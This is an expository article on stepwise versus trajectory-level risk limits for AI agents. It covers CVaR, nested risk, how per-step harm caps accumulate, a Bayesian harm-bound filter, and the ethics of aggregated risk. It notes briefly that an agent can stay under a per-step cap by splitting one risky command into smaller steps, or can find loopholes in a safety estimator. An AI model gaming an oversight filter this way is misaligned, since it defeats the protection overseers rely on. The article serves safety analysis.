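# Stepwise and trajectory-level conservatism in sequential AI decisions

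## Measuring the risk of one decision and of a chain of decisions

An AI agent that acts many times in a row can be cautious by following a stepwise limit, which each action must meet on its own, or a trajectory-level limit, which constrains the total outcome of the run. A stepwise limit is usually easier to build because checking one action doesn't require forecasting everything the agent will do afterwards. However, a run can be unsafe even if each step is safe on its own.

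Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to repair a piece of software, reading and editing files, running commands, and perhaps sending a message. Before each step, a safety test estimates the risk and allows the step only if the estimate is below a limit. Even if all 100 steps pass, we may know very little about the risk of the whole run. How much we know depends on what the test measures, how the losses from different steps are related, and whether the per-step estimates can be combined into one for the whole run. This problem arose earlier in mathematical finance, for portfolios that a bank holds over several periods, and researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have since borrowed the tools developed there.

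### The scenario tree

The usual picture is a scenario tree. The root is the present, each node is a situation that may arise after some number of steps, the branches leaving a node are what may happen next, and each leaf is one complete way the task may go. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) uses a three-step tree in which every node splits into "up" and "down". The tree has eight leaves, from uuu to ddd. Each node's label records the moves that led to it, so udd and dud are different leaves even if the damage at the end is the same.

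For an agent, that record includes its own actions. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty, and defines a history as the sequence of states and actions so far, ending in the current state: $h_k = (x_0, a_0, \ldots, x_k)$. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each possible action, for every history. A policy is Markovian if it uses only the current state from the history. The number of steps is the horizon, $T$, and one full path from root to leaf is a trajectory.

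Let $Z_t$ be the loss at step $t$, with positive values being bad. The total loss is $Z = Z_1 + \cdots + Z_T$. Fixing the policy leaves only chance in the tree, so every leaf has a probability and $Z$ is an ordinary random variable. Comparing policies means comparing these random variables, which requires a rule for deciding which is worse.

### Risk measures and the coherence axioms

A risk measure $\rho$ is a function that turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into one number, the certain cost judged equally bad. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain it with a fictional certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit an amount $\rho(Z)$ before the robot starts work. A risk-neutral agency asks for the expected cost. An agency that wants to be covered whatever happens asks for the worst possible cost, and by that standard a self-driving car should never drive.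 The measures of interest fall between the expected cost and the worst possible cost.

A coherent risk measure is one that satisfies four axioms, for all costs $Z$ and $Z'$:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$ | A cost that is never larger is never riskier |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$ for any constant $c$ | A sure extra cost adds exactly itself to the risk |
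| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\beta Z) = \beta\rho(Z)$ for $\beta \ge 0$ | Changing the unit of cost changes the risk in proportion |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$ | Two costs together are at most as risky as the two taken separately |

These exclude some popular risk measures, even though they look mild. One such measure is the mean cost plus the variance. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers across the same four equally likely outcomes. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is lower in one outcome and equal in the others, yet it scores 3.75 against the second's 3.4375 because its costs are more spread out. A robot that minimised this score would therefore pick the worse controller.

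Subadditivity matters most for long tasks because it is the axiom about sums, but the case for applying it universally is weaker. Majumdar and Pavone accept it for high-level decisions, where spreading risk over several activities makes sense, but have doubts about it for low-level control. If a humanoid robot is penalized separately for a tilting torso and a wandering gaze, it still cannot do the two "tasks" separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean.

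### Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk (VaR) at tail level $a$ is the cost exceeded with probability at most $a$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_a(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le a\}.$$

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) at level $a$ is the average cost in the worst fraction $a$ of cases. Formally, it averages VaR over all the smaller levels:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(Z) = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \mathrm{VaR}_t(Z)\,dt.$$

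Conditional value-at-risk is also called average value-at-risk, expected shortfall and tail value-at-risk. Conventions for stating its level also vary. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) uses a confidence level, so its 0.95 is a tail level of 0.05.

Take an invented task that costs 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02. The expected cost is 2.8. At tail level 0.05, VaR is 10, because the chance of a cost above 10 is only 0.02 while the chance of a cost above 0 is 0.10. For CVaR, collect the worst 5% of cases. The cost of 100 supplies 2 percentage points, and the remaining 3 come from the cases that cost 10:

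$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(Z) = \frac{0.02 \times 100 + 0.03 \times 10}{0.05} = 46.$$

Only 3 of the 8 percentage points at cost 10 enter the sum, which Rockafellar and Uryasev describe as splitting the atom of probability. It is easy to make the mistake of averaging all costs of at least 10, which would give 28, or only the costs above 10, which would give 100. Unlike CVaR, neither of these averages is a coherent risk measure when individual costs have positive probability.

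If the worst cost rises from 100 to a million, VaR stays at 10 because it does not depend on the size of the costs beyond it, while CVaR jumps to 400,006. VaR also fails subadditivity, so two actions can each pass a stepwise test that they fail together. For example, if two independent actions each have a 4% chance of costing 100, each has a VaR of 0 at level 0.05. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. CVaR is 80 for each action and 103.2 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

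### Risk as the worst expected cost over a set of distributions

Every coherent risk measure has a second description, the dual form. For each coherent $\rho$ there is a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[Z].$$

The risk is the largest expected cost that an imagined opponent could cause by replacing the original distribution $P$ with any member of $\mathcal{Q}$. The same calculation expresses both caution about bad luck and caution about having the wrong probabilities.

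For CVaR at level $a$, the set contains every distribution whose density relative to $P$ is at most $1/a$. On a finite tree, the opponent may therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/a$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. In the invented task, $1/a = 20$. The opponent raises the probability of the cost of 100 from 0.02 to the maximum of 0.40, puts the remaining 0.60 on the cost of 10, and leaves nothing on 0. The expected cost is $0.40 \times 100 + 0.60 \times 10 = 46$, as before.

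When the level $a$ is 1, the ceiling is 1, so the opponent can't change anything and CVaR equals the expectation. The ceiling rises as $a$ shrinks, and in this example CVaR equals the worst case, 100, at any level of 0.02 or lower.

One coherent measure stays at or below another for every possible cost exactly when its set of distributions (taken closed and convex) lies inside the other's. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) uses this fact to compare measures. Describing measures by sets of distributions also gives a bound for agents that stay near a trusted base policy, such as imitation of humans. If an agent makes no outcome more than $1/a$ times as likely as the base policy would, its expected cost is at most the base policy's $\mathrm{CVaR}_a$. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of what the base policy would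 produce, meets this condition with $a = q$.

### Static and nested risk

There are two natural ways to use a risk measure on a tree. Static risk applies it once, at the start, to the total cost. For three steps:

$$\text{static risk} = \rho(Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_3).$$

Nested risk starts at the last step and works backwards. Let $\rho_t$ be the one-step risk measure as applied at a node that the agent has reached after $t$ steps, using the probabilities that hold there. Then

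$$\text{nested risk} = \rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \rho_2(Z_3))\big).$$

The innermost term measures the risk of the last step at each second-stage node. The middle term adds that risk, as a future cost, to the cost of the second step and measures the risk of the sum. The outer term repeats this at the root with the cost of the first step. By translation invariance, the formula equals $\rho_0(\rho_1(\rho_2(Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_3)))$, a form often used in finance papers.

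If every node of the eight-leaf tree is a fair coin flip and each "down" costs 1, static CVaR at tail level 0.5 is the average cost of the worst four leaves. The leaf ddd costs 3 and the three leaves with two downs cost 2 each, so the static CVaR is 2.25. The nested CVaR is 3, because the worst half of a single coin flip is "down" and each of the three steps therefore contributes 1. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) includes a two-step chain with a static risk of 3 and a nested risk of 4 at the same tail level.

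In the dual form, the gap arises because the same level, 0.5, limits the opponent differently in the two calculations. Under static CVaR, the opponent can at most double the probability of any leaf, so ddd can rise from 1/8 to only 1/4. Under nested CVaR, the opponent can double the probability of a branch at every node, so three doublings in a row raise ddd from 1/8 to 1.

Static risk is easy to interpret because it describes the distribution of total cost. Nested risk is hard to interpret, as most writers on it acknowledge, but it is time-consistent, which means that if one prospect is at least as risky as another in every state tomorrow, it is also at least as risky today. Reinforcement-learning papers typically use "dynamic risk measure" and "nested risk measure" interchangeably, but *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) points out that a dynamic risk measure is any sequence of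 measures over time and need not be nested.

### Three questions to keep apart

Stepwise limits can bound the risk of the trajectory if the risk measure is coherent. Subadditivity gives $\rho(Z_1 + \cdots + Z_{100}) \le \rho(Z_1) + \cdots + \rho(Z_{100})$, so 100 steps with a risk of at most 0.1 each have a total risk of at most 10, though this bound may be too loose to be useful. It also requires the risk of each step as measured from the start of the run, whereas a safety test at a node measures risk given the history so far.

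A plan can pass a risk test at every step and still fail the same test when measured from the start, as an example from Artzner and colleagues shows when their values are converted into costs. The first step has zero cost and leads to state u or state d with equal probability. In state u, the next step has a cost of 10 with probability 0.6%, 7.5 with probability 2%, and otherwise 0. In state d, it has a cost of 10 with probability 0.9% and otherwise 0. At a tail level of 1%, CVaR is 9 in both states, so a test with a limit of 9 passes at every step. Measured from the start, CVaR is 9.375. Only 0.9% of outcomes in state d have a positive cost, so its worst 1% includes some with zero cost. The calculation from the start replaces these with more of the 7.5-cost outcomes from state u. Majumdar and Pavone show the same pattern at a tail level of 2/3, with a plan that appears acceptable in every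 state after the first step but unacceptable before it.

Iancu and colleagues show that applying the same risk measure at each step can give a higher or lower figure than applying it once, and that this holds for CVaR. Nested risk is higher in the coin tree, but in the example with states u and d it is 9, below the static 9.375. Many people expect nesting to overstate risk. Rigter writes that nested risk compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step, and the managers Iancu and colleagues spoke to suspected "overly conservative" assessments. If nested risk were always higher, keeping it under a limit would also keep static risk under that limit, and much of the difficulty with stepwise tests would go away. Saying that nesting "overstates" risk also assumes that static risk is the correct figure, and someone who cares about how each stage looks when it arrives could equally say that static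 risk is too low.

The two objectives can give different risk values and still choose the same actions, just as doubling every risk value would change no decision. They choose differently if the agent in the coin tree can avoid the three flips by accepting a certain cost of 2.5. The flips have a static CVaR of 2.25, so an agent that minimises static CVaR flips the coins. Their nested CVaR is 3, so an agent that minimises nested CVaR accepts the certain cost instead. If the certain cost were 2, both agents would accept it, and if it were 3.5, both would flip the coins.

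## How a limit on the chance of harm per step adds up over a task

The simplest stepwise limit classes outcomes as harmful or harmless, regardless of how bad the harm is. It allows an action only if the action's chance of causing harm is at most a cap, $d$. A cap of 0.1% is strict for one action, but an agent that takes 1,000 actions under it can have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

### A cap that holds after every history

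Suppose that after every history without harm, the next action has a chance of harm of at most $d$. Let $S_t$ be the probability that the first $t$ steps are all harmless. At least a fraction $1-d$ of the harmless runs stay harmless for one more step, so $S_{t+1} \ge (1-d)S_t$. Since $S_0 = 1$, applying this $T$ times gives

$$P(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le 1-(1-d)^T.$$

The bound holds even if the steps aren't independent, because the cap applies at every step, whatever happened before. The agent can react to what it finds, take bigger risks within the cap when things go well, or keep returning to the same fragile file. The bound is exact for an agent that takes the maximum allowed risk at every step, which is the case to plan for if riskier actions tend to get more done.

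| Cap per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When $d$ is small, the bound is close to $1-e^{-dT}$, so it depends almost entirely on the product $dT$. A cap ten times stricter therefore allows a run about ten times longer at the same total risk. With a cap of 0.1% per step, the bound passes one half at step 693.

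### A cap on each step's average chance

A developer may know only a step's unconditional probability of harm, which is an average over all the ways the run could have gone before that step. Capping this average gives a weaker guarantee than capping the probability of harm for every possible history of the run.

Suppose one file in a folder of 1,000 is a trap and the agent opens each file once, in random order. Each opening has a 0.1% chance of being the harmful one, but the run is certain to cause harm. A check that used the history would catch this after one harmless file, because the chance for the next is 1 in 999, which is over the 0.1% cap. Now suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that someone has misconfigured the agent's credentials. If they have, all 1,000 steps leak data, and otherwise none do. Each step again has a 0.1% chance of harm, and the whole run has the same 0.1%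 chance.

If each of a task's $T$ steps has an unconditional chance of harm of exactly $d$, the chance of at least one harm is lowest, at $d$, when the harms all occur together. It is highest when they overlap as little as possible, at $Td$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Independent harms fall in between, at $1-(1-d)^T$. The expected number of harmful steps is $Td$ in every case, so a low chance of any harm may only mean that the harms are concentrated in a few runs.

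Hidden harm weakens a history-based check in the same way. If the agent introduces a bug that nobody notices until a week later, the history doesn't show whether the run is still harmless, so capping each step's chance of harm given that history guarantees only the looser limit on the total chance, $Td$.

### Splitting a total over the steps

The upper limit comes from the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. Let $A_t$ be the event that step $t$ causes harm. Whenever at least one of these events happens, the number of them that happen is at least 1. The probability of at least one harm therefore can't exceed the expected number:

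$$P(A_1 \cup \cdots \cup A_T) \le P(A_1) + \cdots + P(A_T).$$

To keep the total chance of harm at or below $D$, a developer can give each of the $T$ steps an equal limit of $d = D/T$. With $D$ at 1% and 1,000 steps, that is 0.001% per step. If the per-step limit holds after every history, the sharper formula gives $1-(1-D)^{1/T}$, or 0.001005%, so knowing more about the dependence between steps barely raises the limit here. The equal split requires a known number of steps.

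Control engineers have worked on this problem for vehicles using joint chance constraints, which limit the probability that any of several requirements fails. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) built a planner that accepts instructions such as flying from one town to another within 30 minutes with less than a 0.001% chance of failure. Earlier planners used Boole's inequality and gave every requirement a fixed, equal share of the allowed risk, which Ono and colleagues found needlessly cautious. Their planner chooses the shares and the route together, an approach they call risk allocation.

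An unequal split helps, for example, on a flight of ten steps with a total allowance of 1%, where only one step passes close to a storm. If position errors follow a normal distribution, an equal share of 0.1% requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations at every step. Giving the step near the storm 0.91% and each of the others 0.01% keeps the total at 1% and reduces the margin at the storm to 2.36 standard deviations. The margin at the other nine steps rises to 3.72, but this doesn't affect the route because those steps are in open sky.

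*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) includes a simulated comparison with a total allowance of 0.03. With an equal split, the true chance of failure was far below 0.03 because many steps used little of their shares. An iterative method that reassigned the shares brought it close to 0.03. Some of this waste can be avoided without any search. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) sets the allowance to zero for constraints that the chosen route makes irrelevant, which leaves more for the rest. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the basic method of replacing a joint constraint with individual ones whose allowances add up to at most the total.

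A flight planner can divide the allowed risk unevenly among steps in advance because it has a map and a model of the errors. Ono and colleagues assume linear dynamics and normally distributed disturbances. An agent repairing software can rarely predict which steps will be dangerous or how many there will be, so a fixed uneven split is harder to justify than a risk budget that changes during the task.

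### Value-at-Risk can miss the harm entirely

A per-step test based on VaR does worse than a loose cap. An action with a 4% chance of costing 100 has a VaR of 0 at tail level 0.05, so the measured risk is zero at every step. Over 100 independent steps of this kind, the chance of at least one harm is 98.3%, and the VaR of the total cost at the same tail level is 700.

Nesting VaR doesn't help. At the last step, VaR adds 0 to the cost so far. The step before it therefore still adds either no cost, with probability 96%, or 100, with probability 4%, so its VaR is also 0. Repeating this back to the first step gives a nested VaR of 0 for the whole run. Cheridito and Stadje (2009) show in *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives* that VaR composed period by period is time-consistent but not coherent, whereas composed CVaR is both. CVaR does count the harm at each step. For an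 all-or-nothing harm whose probability $p$ is at most the tail level $a$, CVaR is the cost times $p/a$, so a CVaR limit on such steps is a probability cap in different units and adds up in the way already described.

Earlier finance models implied that value-at-risk (VaR) limits push traders into greater exposure in some states and make extreme losses more likely. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* traces those conclusions to models that were static or dynamically inconsistent, and finds that the concerns do not apply in a dynamically consistent model. That result is not a reliable guide for agents that can do rare, discrete damage. When losses are roughly normal, VaR rises with their spread, so limiting VaR also limits extreme losses. But a VaR limit does not restrict a harm whose probability is just below the tail level.

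Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that decision rules that ignore improbable states can give different verdicts depending on how one describes the world. A cap on the probability of harm per step has the same weakness, because its verdicts depend on how the task is divided into steps. A single command with a 6% chance of harm exceeds a 5% cap, but an agent that splits it into two commands with about a 3% chance each stays under the cap both times. The definition of a step is therefore part of the limit, since an agent that can choose how finely to divide its work can choose how much risk the cap allows.

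### Bounding the chance of harm when the model may be wrong

So far we have assumed that the chance of harm is known, but in practice an overseer has only an estimate from a model of the world that may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the true chance of harm, which a filter could use at run time to reject actions. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote misses the danger if the member with the right theory is outvoted. Following the most pessimistic member is safe but may be absurdly cautious, so the method considers only pessimists whose theories remain plausible given the data.

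The system starts with a countable list of theories and a prior that assigns the true one positive probability, and it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound for an action is the highest chance of harm that any plausible theory assigns to it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true chance of harm stays at or below the bound for every action at every step.

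The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average as data come in. The reciprocal therefore has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory always keeps enough weight to stay in the plausible set.

Because the guarantee covers all steps at once, the chance $\delta$ of a wrong model enters the total only once. Suppose the filter rejects any action whose bound exceeds $C$, and a harm ends the run. As long as the truth is in the plausible set, every action that passes has a true chance of harm of at most $C$. Combining this with the formula for a constant cap gives

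$$P(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta + 1-(1-C)^T.$$

With $\delta$ at 1% and $C$ at 0.1%, the limit on the chance of harm over the whole task is 10.5% for 100 steps and 64% for 1,000. Nearly all of that comes from the per-step risk adding up.

The experiment that accompanies the theorem shows the same problem on a small scale. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options with unknown average rewards, for at most 25 steps, and the game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold. One of the filters uses the true chance of an explosion, which would not normally be known. It almost eliminated deaths when the per-step cap $C$ was small enough, but at $C = 0.1$ the agent died often. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions at exactly 0.1 each would kill it with a probability of about 0.93. Knowing each step's exact risk therefore did not protect the agent when the cap was too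 high for the length of the game. Keeping the total risk to 5% over 25 steps would require a cap of about 0.2%.

The theorem also needs a very small $\alpha$, which causes more difficulty than lowering the cap. The experiment has 1,024 equally likely reward vectors, so a $\delta$ of 5% requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The filter rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0 and rarely rejected any when $\alpha$ was close to 1. At values close to 1, it also usually underestimated the chance of harm for actions whose true chance was 0.5. A simpler result in the same paper uses one cautious theory instead of the plausible set. However, it assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, which an agent that learns and changes its behaviour doesn't produce, and it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

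The theorem also applies if "harm" means harm at any point in the rest of the run, in which case one check at the start bounds the chance of harm over the whole trajectory. But each theory must then predict everything the agent will do, including how it will respond when the filter blocks it. A stepwise test was attractive mainly because it avoided that forecast. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to correct for errors in a learned estimator and how to ensure that the agent hasn't found loopholes in it.

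### The dispute over risky acts in ethics

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) uses the same sum to argue against moral theories that prohibit some kinds of act whatever the consequences. A theory that says killing an innocent person is always wrong must also say when it is wrong to risk killing one. Forbidding every such risk would rule out nearly every act, and forbidding only acts that are certain to kill would rule out almost none, so the natural compromise is to forbid an act once the chance is high enough.

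Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, retells their main case. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The theory requires the shot if the skier means to kill and prohibits it if the skier is oblivious. If the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being oblivious, each shot on its own falls below the threshold. Together, the two shots carry a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which exceeds it.

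Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls the relevant principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is appropriate whether or not a person does the other, then doing both should be appropriate. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb with two wires, where cutting either one alone defuses it but cutting both sets it off.

One reply is to apply the threshold to sequences of acts, so that the first shot uses up most of the permitted risk and the second becomes wrong. Huemer grants that this looks plausible for two acts but argues that it fails for a policy. Suppose a sequence may carry at most a 1% risk of punishing an innocent person, and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001%. After about 1,000 convictions at that limit, the sequence reaches the threshold, and after a million, the court has almost certainly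 punished someone innocent. A fixed limit on the sequence would therefore prohibit nearly any system of criminal justice. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If all juries count, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country, and if only a juror's own cases count, the standard depends on who is on the jury.

An AI developer faces both difficulties. A 1% limit on the total chance of harm might apply to one task, one agent, or every copy of the model running that day, and the more steps it covers, the lower the cap on each step must be. For the absolutist, the threshold is supposed to mark a real moral boundary, so it is a problem if it moves with the number of trials. But the developer can treat the cap on each step as just a way to meet the total, so there is no paradox in lowering it for a longer task. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation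 of Risks*, makes a similar point about permission in general, arguing that permission to take each risk does not amount to permission to take them all.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, instead apply the threshold to each person at risk. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of wrongful death, so the rule permits both shots. In Huemer's counterexample to such views, a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million innocent people in each. With a threshold of 10% per person, the rule prohibits the first and can permit the second. The reply also does little to solve the problem of repeated risks to the same person, the usual situation for an agent that works through a thousand steps for one user.

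Tarsney instead denies that a sequence has a risk of its own to assess. Only single choices do, and a sequence's permissibility depends on theirs. This avoids the contradiction, but Jackson and Smith had already described a variant in which the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that this is still two choices carried out by one movement. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, however, there is just one choice, and its risk exceeds the threshold. The same two deaths are then permissible only for someone who could also have shot the skiers separately. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback. The rule would be strange for software, since an agent would be allowed to delete two folders with one script only if it could also have deleted them one at a time.

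In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that a problem of this kind arises for any theory that judges an act by its own prospects, without comparing it to the alternatives. No such theory can give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, prohibit others, and also treat morally equivalent acts alike, whether they are described singly or as a sequence. One of the solutions Lee-Stronach defends drops the threshold and ranks options by expected wrongdoing, using good consequences only to break ties. Expected wrongs add up over steps, so the verdicts on individual acts no longer conflict with the verdict on the whole plan. But an agent that can always decline to act would then decline almost everything, however useful, unless inaction carried comparable risks.

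Huemer would rather give up absolute priority. If a certain wrong has weight $W$, a chance $p$ of it counts for $pW$ against an act. These amounts also add up neatly over a task, but the rule sets no limit on the total chance of harm. Ono and colleagues object to planners that handle failure with a large penalty for that reason. Suppose a harm has weight 1,000 and each step gains 2 at a 0.1% chance of harm. Each step is worth taking, since its risk counts for only 1 against it. The whole run of 1,000 steps is then worth taking too, even though it has a 63% chance of at least one harm if the steps are independent.

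## Time consistency and why it forces risk to be computed step by step

In the marksman's problem, the verdict on single shots conflicted with the verdict on the pair. An agent can also reverse its verdict on an unchanged plan just because it assesses the plan again one step later. Time consistency rules out such reversals. A family of risk measures is time-consistent only if it is nested, so time consistency requires computing risk step by step.

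### A preference that reverses whatever happens

*Coherent Acceptability Measures in Multiperiod Models* (Roorda, Engwerda and Schumacher, 2002) gives a small example of a reversal in terms of gains, which Iancu and colleagues adapt to costs. There are two successive moves, each up or down. The agent has two models, one in which the chance of an up move is 0.4 at both steps and one in which it is 0.6 at both steps. Its risk measure is the larger of the two expected costs. It can take a gamble that costs 100 if the two moves differ and nothing if they match.

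Suppose a gamble costs 100 if two independent moves differ, and the agent has two models, one with a 0.4 probability of an up move and the other with 0.6. The agent measures risk as the higher of the two expected costs. Under either model, the moves differ with probability $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so the gamble's risk today is 48. If the first move is up, the gamble costs 100 if the next is down, which has probability 0.6 under the 0.4 model, so the risk rises to 60. If the first move is down, the costly move is up, which has probability 0.6 under the 0.6 model, so the risk is again 60. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to a sure cost of 50 today, but will prefer the sure cost tomorrow whichever way the first move goes.

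Suppose the agent starts with the sure cost. It will pay 1 to swap it for the gamble, because the gamble's risk plus the fee is 49, which is less than 50. After the first move it will pay 5 to swap back, because the sure cost plus the fee is 55, which is less than the gamble's risk of 60. It ends up with the sure cost of 50 again and has paid 6 for nothing. The two fees could total almost 12.

The dual form explains the reversal. Today the imagined opponent must pick one model for the whole tree. The 0.4 model gives an expected cost of 60 after an up move and 40 after a down move, and the 0.6 model reverses these costs. Tomorrow the opponent can pick the model after seeing the first move, and so can get 60 after either move. If the opponent could choose a model separately at every node from the start, the two distributions would become eight and the gamble's risk today would also be 60. A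 set of distributions that allows this is called rectangular, or "product type" by Roorda and colleagues. With the rectangular set, the agent prefers the sure cost on both days.

An agent that foresees the second swap will refuse the first, since the two together would leave it with a cost of 56. It then keeps a cost of 50 although it rates the gamble at 48. Its current preferences still conflict with its later ones, so it would accept up to 2 in extra cost for a way to stop itself from swapping back.

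### The axiom and the nested form

Let $\rho_t(Z)$ be the risk of the total cost $Z$ as assessed after $t$ steps. The measures are time-consistent if, for all costs $Z$ and $Z'$,

$$\rho_{t+1}(Z) \ge \rho_{t+1}(Z') \text{ in every state} \;\Rightarrow\; \rho_t(Z) \ge \rho_t(Z').$$

Riedel's *Dynamic coherent risk measures* (2004) presents time consistency as a matter of rationality, since an institution's risk assessments should not contradict each other over time.

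The proof that the axiom forces a nested form is short, as Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, show. Assume translation invariance, and assume that a cost of 0 has a risk of 0. Take any cost $Z$ and let $Z' = \rho_{t+1}(Z)$, the figure that tomorrow's assessment will produce. Today $Z'$ is uncertain, but tomorrow it will be a known constant, so its risk tomorrow will be $Z'$ itself. $Z$ and $Z'$ therefore have the same risk in every state tomorrow. Applying the axiom in both directions gives them the same risk today:

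$$\rho_t(Z) = \rho_t(\rho_{t+1}(Z)).$$

Repeating the substitution up to the last step gives the nested formula. Conversely, suppose the measures are nested and each one-step measure is monotone. If $Z$ is at least as risky as $Z'$ in every state tomorrow, then by monotonicity today's one-step measure makes $Z$ at least as risky as $Z'$ today.

Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier (2019), in *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*, prove a version that needs neither probabilities nor the coherence axioms. They split a prospect into a head, which covers events up to some date, and a tail, which covers the rest. If swapping one tail for another with the same assessment never changes the assessment of the whole, then the assessment of the whole can depend on the tail only through the tail's assessment. This is what a nested formula means. The assessment that an agent carries back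 from a later node must therefore contain everything about the future that matters to its earlier decisions.

The theorem does not specify the one-step measures, which can differ from node to node. Iancu and colleagues consider the need to specify them all a practical drawback. Shapiro and Pichler interpret nested risk as the total premiums paid by an owner who buys insurance at each stage for the period that follows. The nested form also allows dynamic programming, in which the agent solves the last step first and works backwards.

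Time consistency is an older idea than coherent risk measures. Gérard and colleagues trace it to Strotz, who studied in the mid-1950s whether people keep to their consumption plans. Epstein and Schneider obtained a related result in economics in 2003, and Roorda, Schumacher and Engwerda describe their theorem as similar to it in the published version (2005) of the paper with the gamble. Riedel applied the axiom to coherent risk measures in 2004. Shapiro and Pichler credit a 2007 paper by Artzner and colleagues with the step from the axiom to the nested form. In 2010 Ruszczyński applied time-consistent risk measures to Markov decision processes.

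### The conflict with measures that depend only on the distribution

Almost no familiar risk measure gives the same result when applied at every step as when applied once to the whole run. CVaR, for example, does not. Most familiar measures are law invariant, which means that they depend only on the probability distribution of the cost. Shapiro and Pichler report a theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer which implies that, under some regularity conditions, the expectation and the worst case are the only law-invariant coherent measures that equal their own nested form. If positive homogeneity is not required, the entropic risk measure, which comes from exponential utility, also equals its nested form.

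Gérard and colleagues show that CVaR can be time-inconsistent, using an example with four equally likely outcomes. The first step leads to a state "left" or a state "right", and each state has two outcomes. Plan A has a loss of 3 in both left outcomes and losses of 2 and 1 on the right. Plan B has losses of 1 and 3 on the left and a loss of 2 in both right outcomes. At a tail level of 0.5, CVaR computed tomorrow is the larger loss in the state reached, so both plans have a risk of 3 on the left and 2 on the right. CVaR computed today averages the two largest of the four losses, which gives 3 for plan A and 2.5 for plan B. Plan B is therefore less risky today, although the plans will be equally risky tomorrow in either state. Nested CVaR is 3 for both plans, which removes the inconsistency but hides the fact that plan A has a loss of 3 half the time and plan B only a quarter of the time.

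Nested CVaR can also differ between two prospects whose total costs have the same distribution. For example, at a tail level of 0.1, a 1% chance of a cost of 100 has a CVaR of 10 if a single event decides the outcome. If the information instead arrives in two stages, where a warning appears with probability 10% and the cost follows a warning with probability 10%, the chance of the cost is still 1%, but nested CVaR is 100. This is because CVaR after a warning is 100, and the warning makes up the entire worst 10% of cases as seen from the start.

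An overseer can estimate static CVaR from a log of total costs over many complete runs, but to estimate nested CVaR, they must also know what the agent could have learned at each step, and in what order. Nested CVaR also depends on how finely the developer divides the task into steps, as does a cap on the chance of harm.

### Consistent preferences and consistent policies

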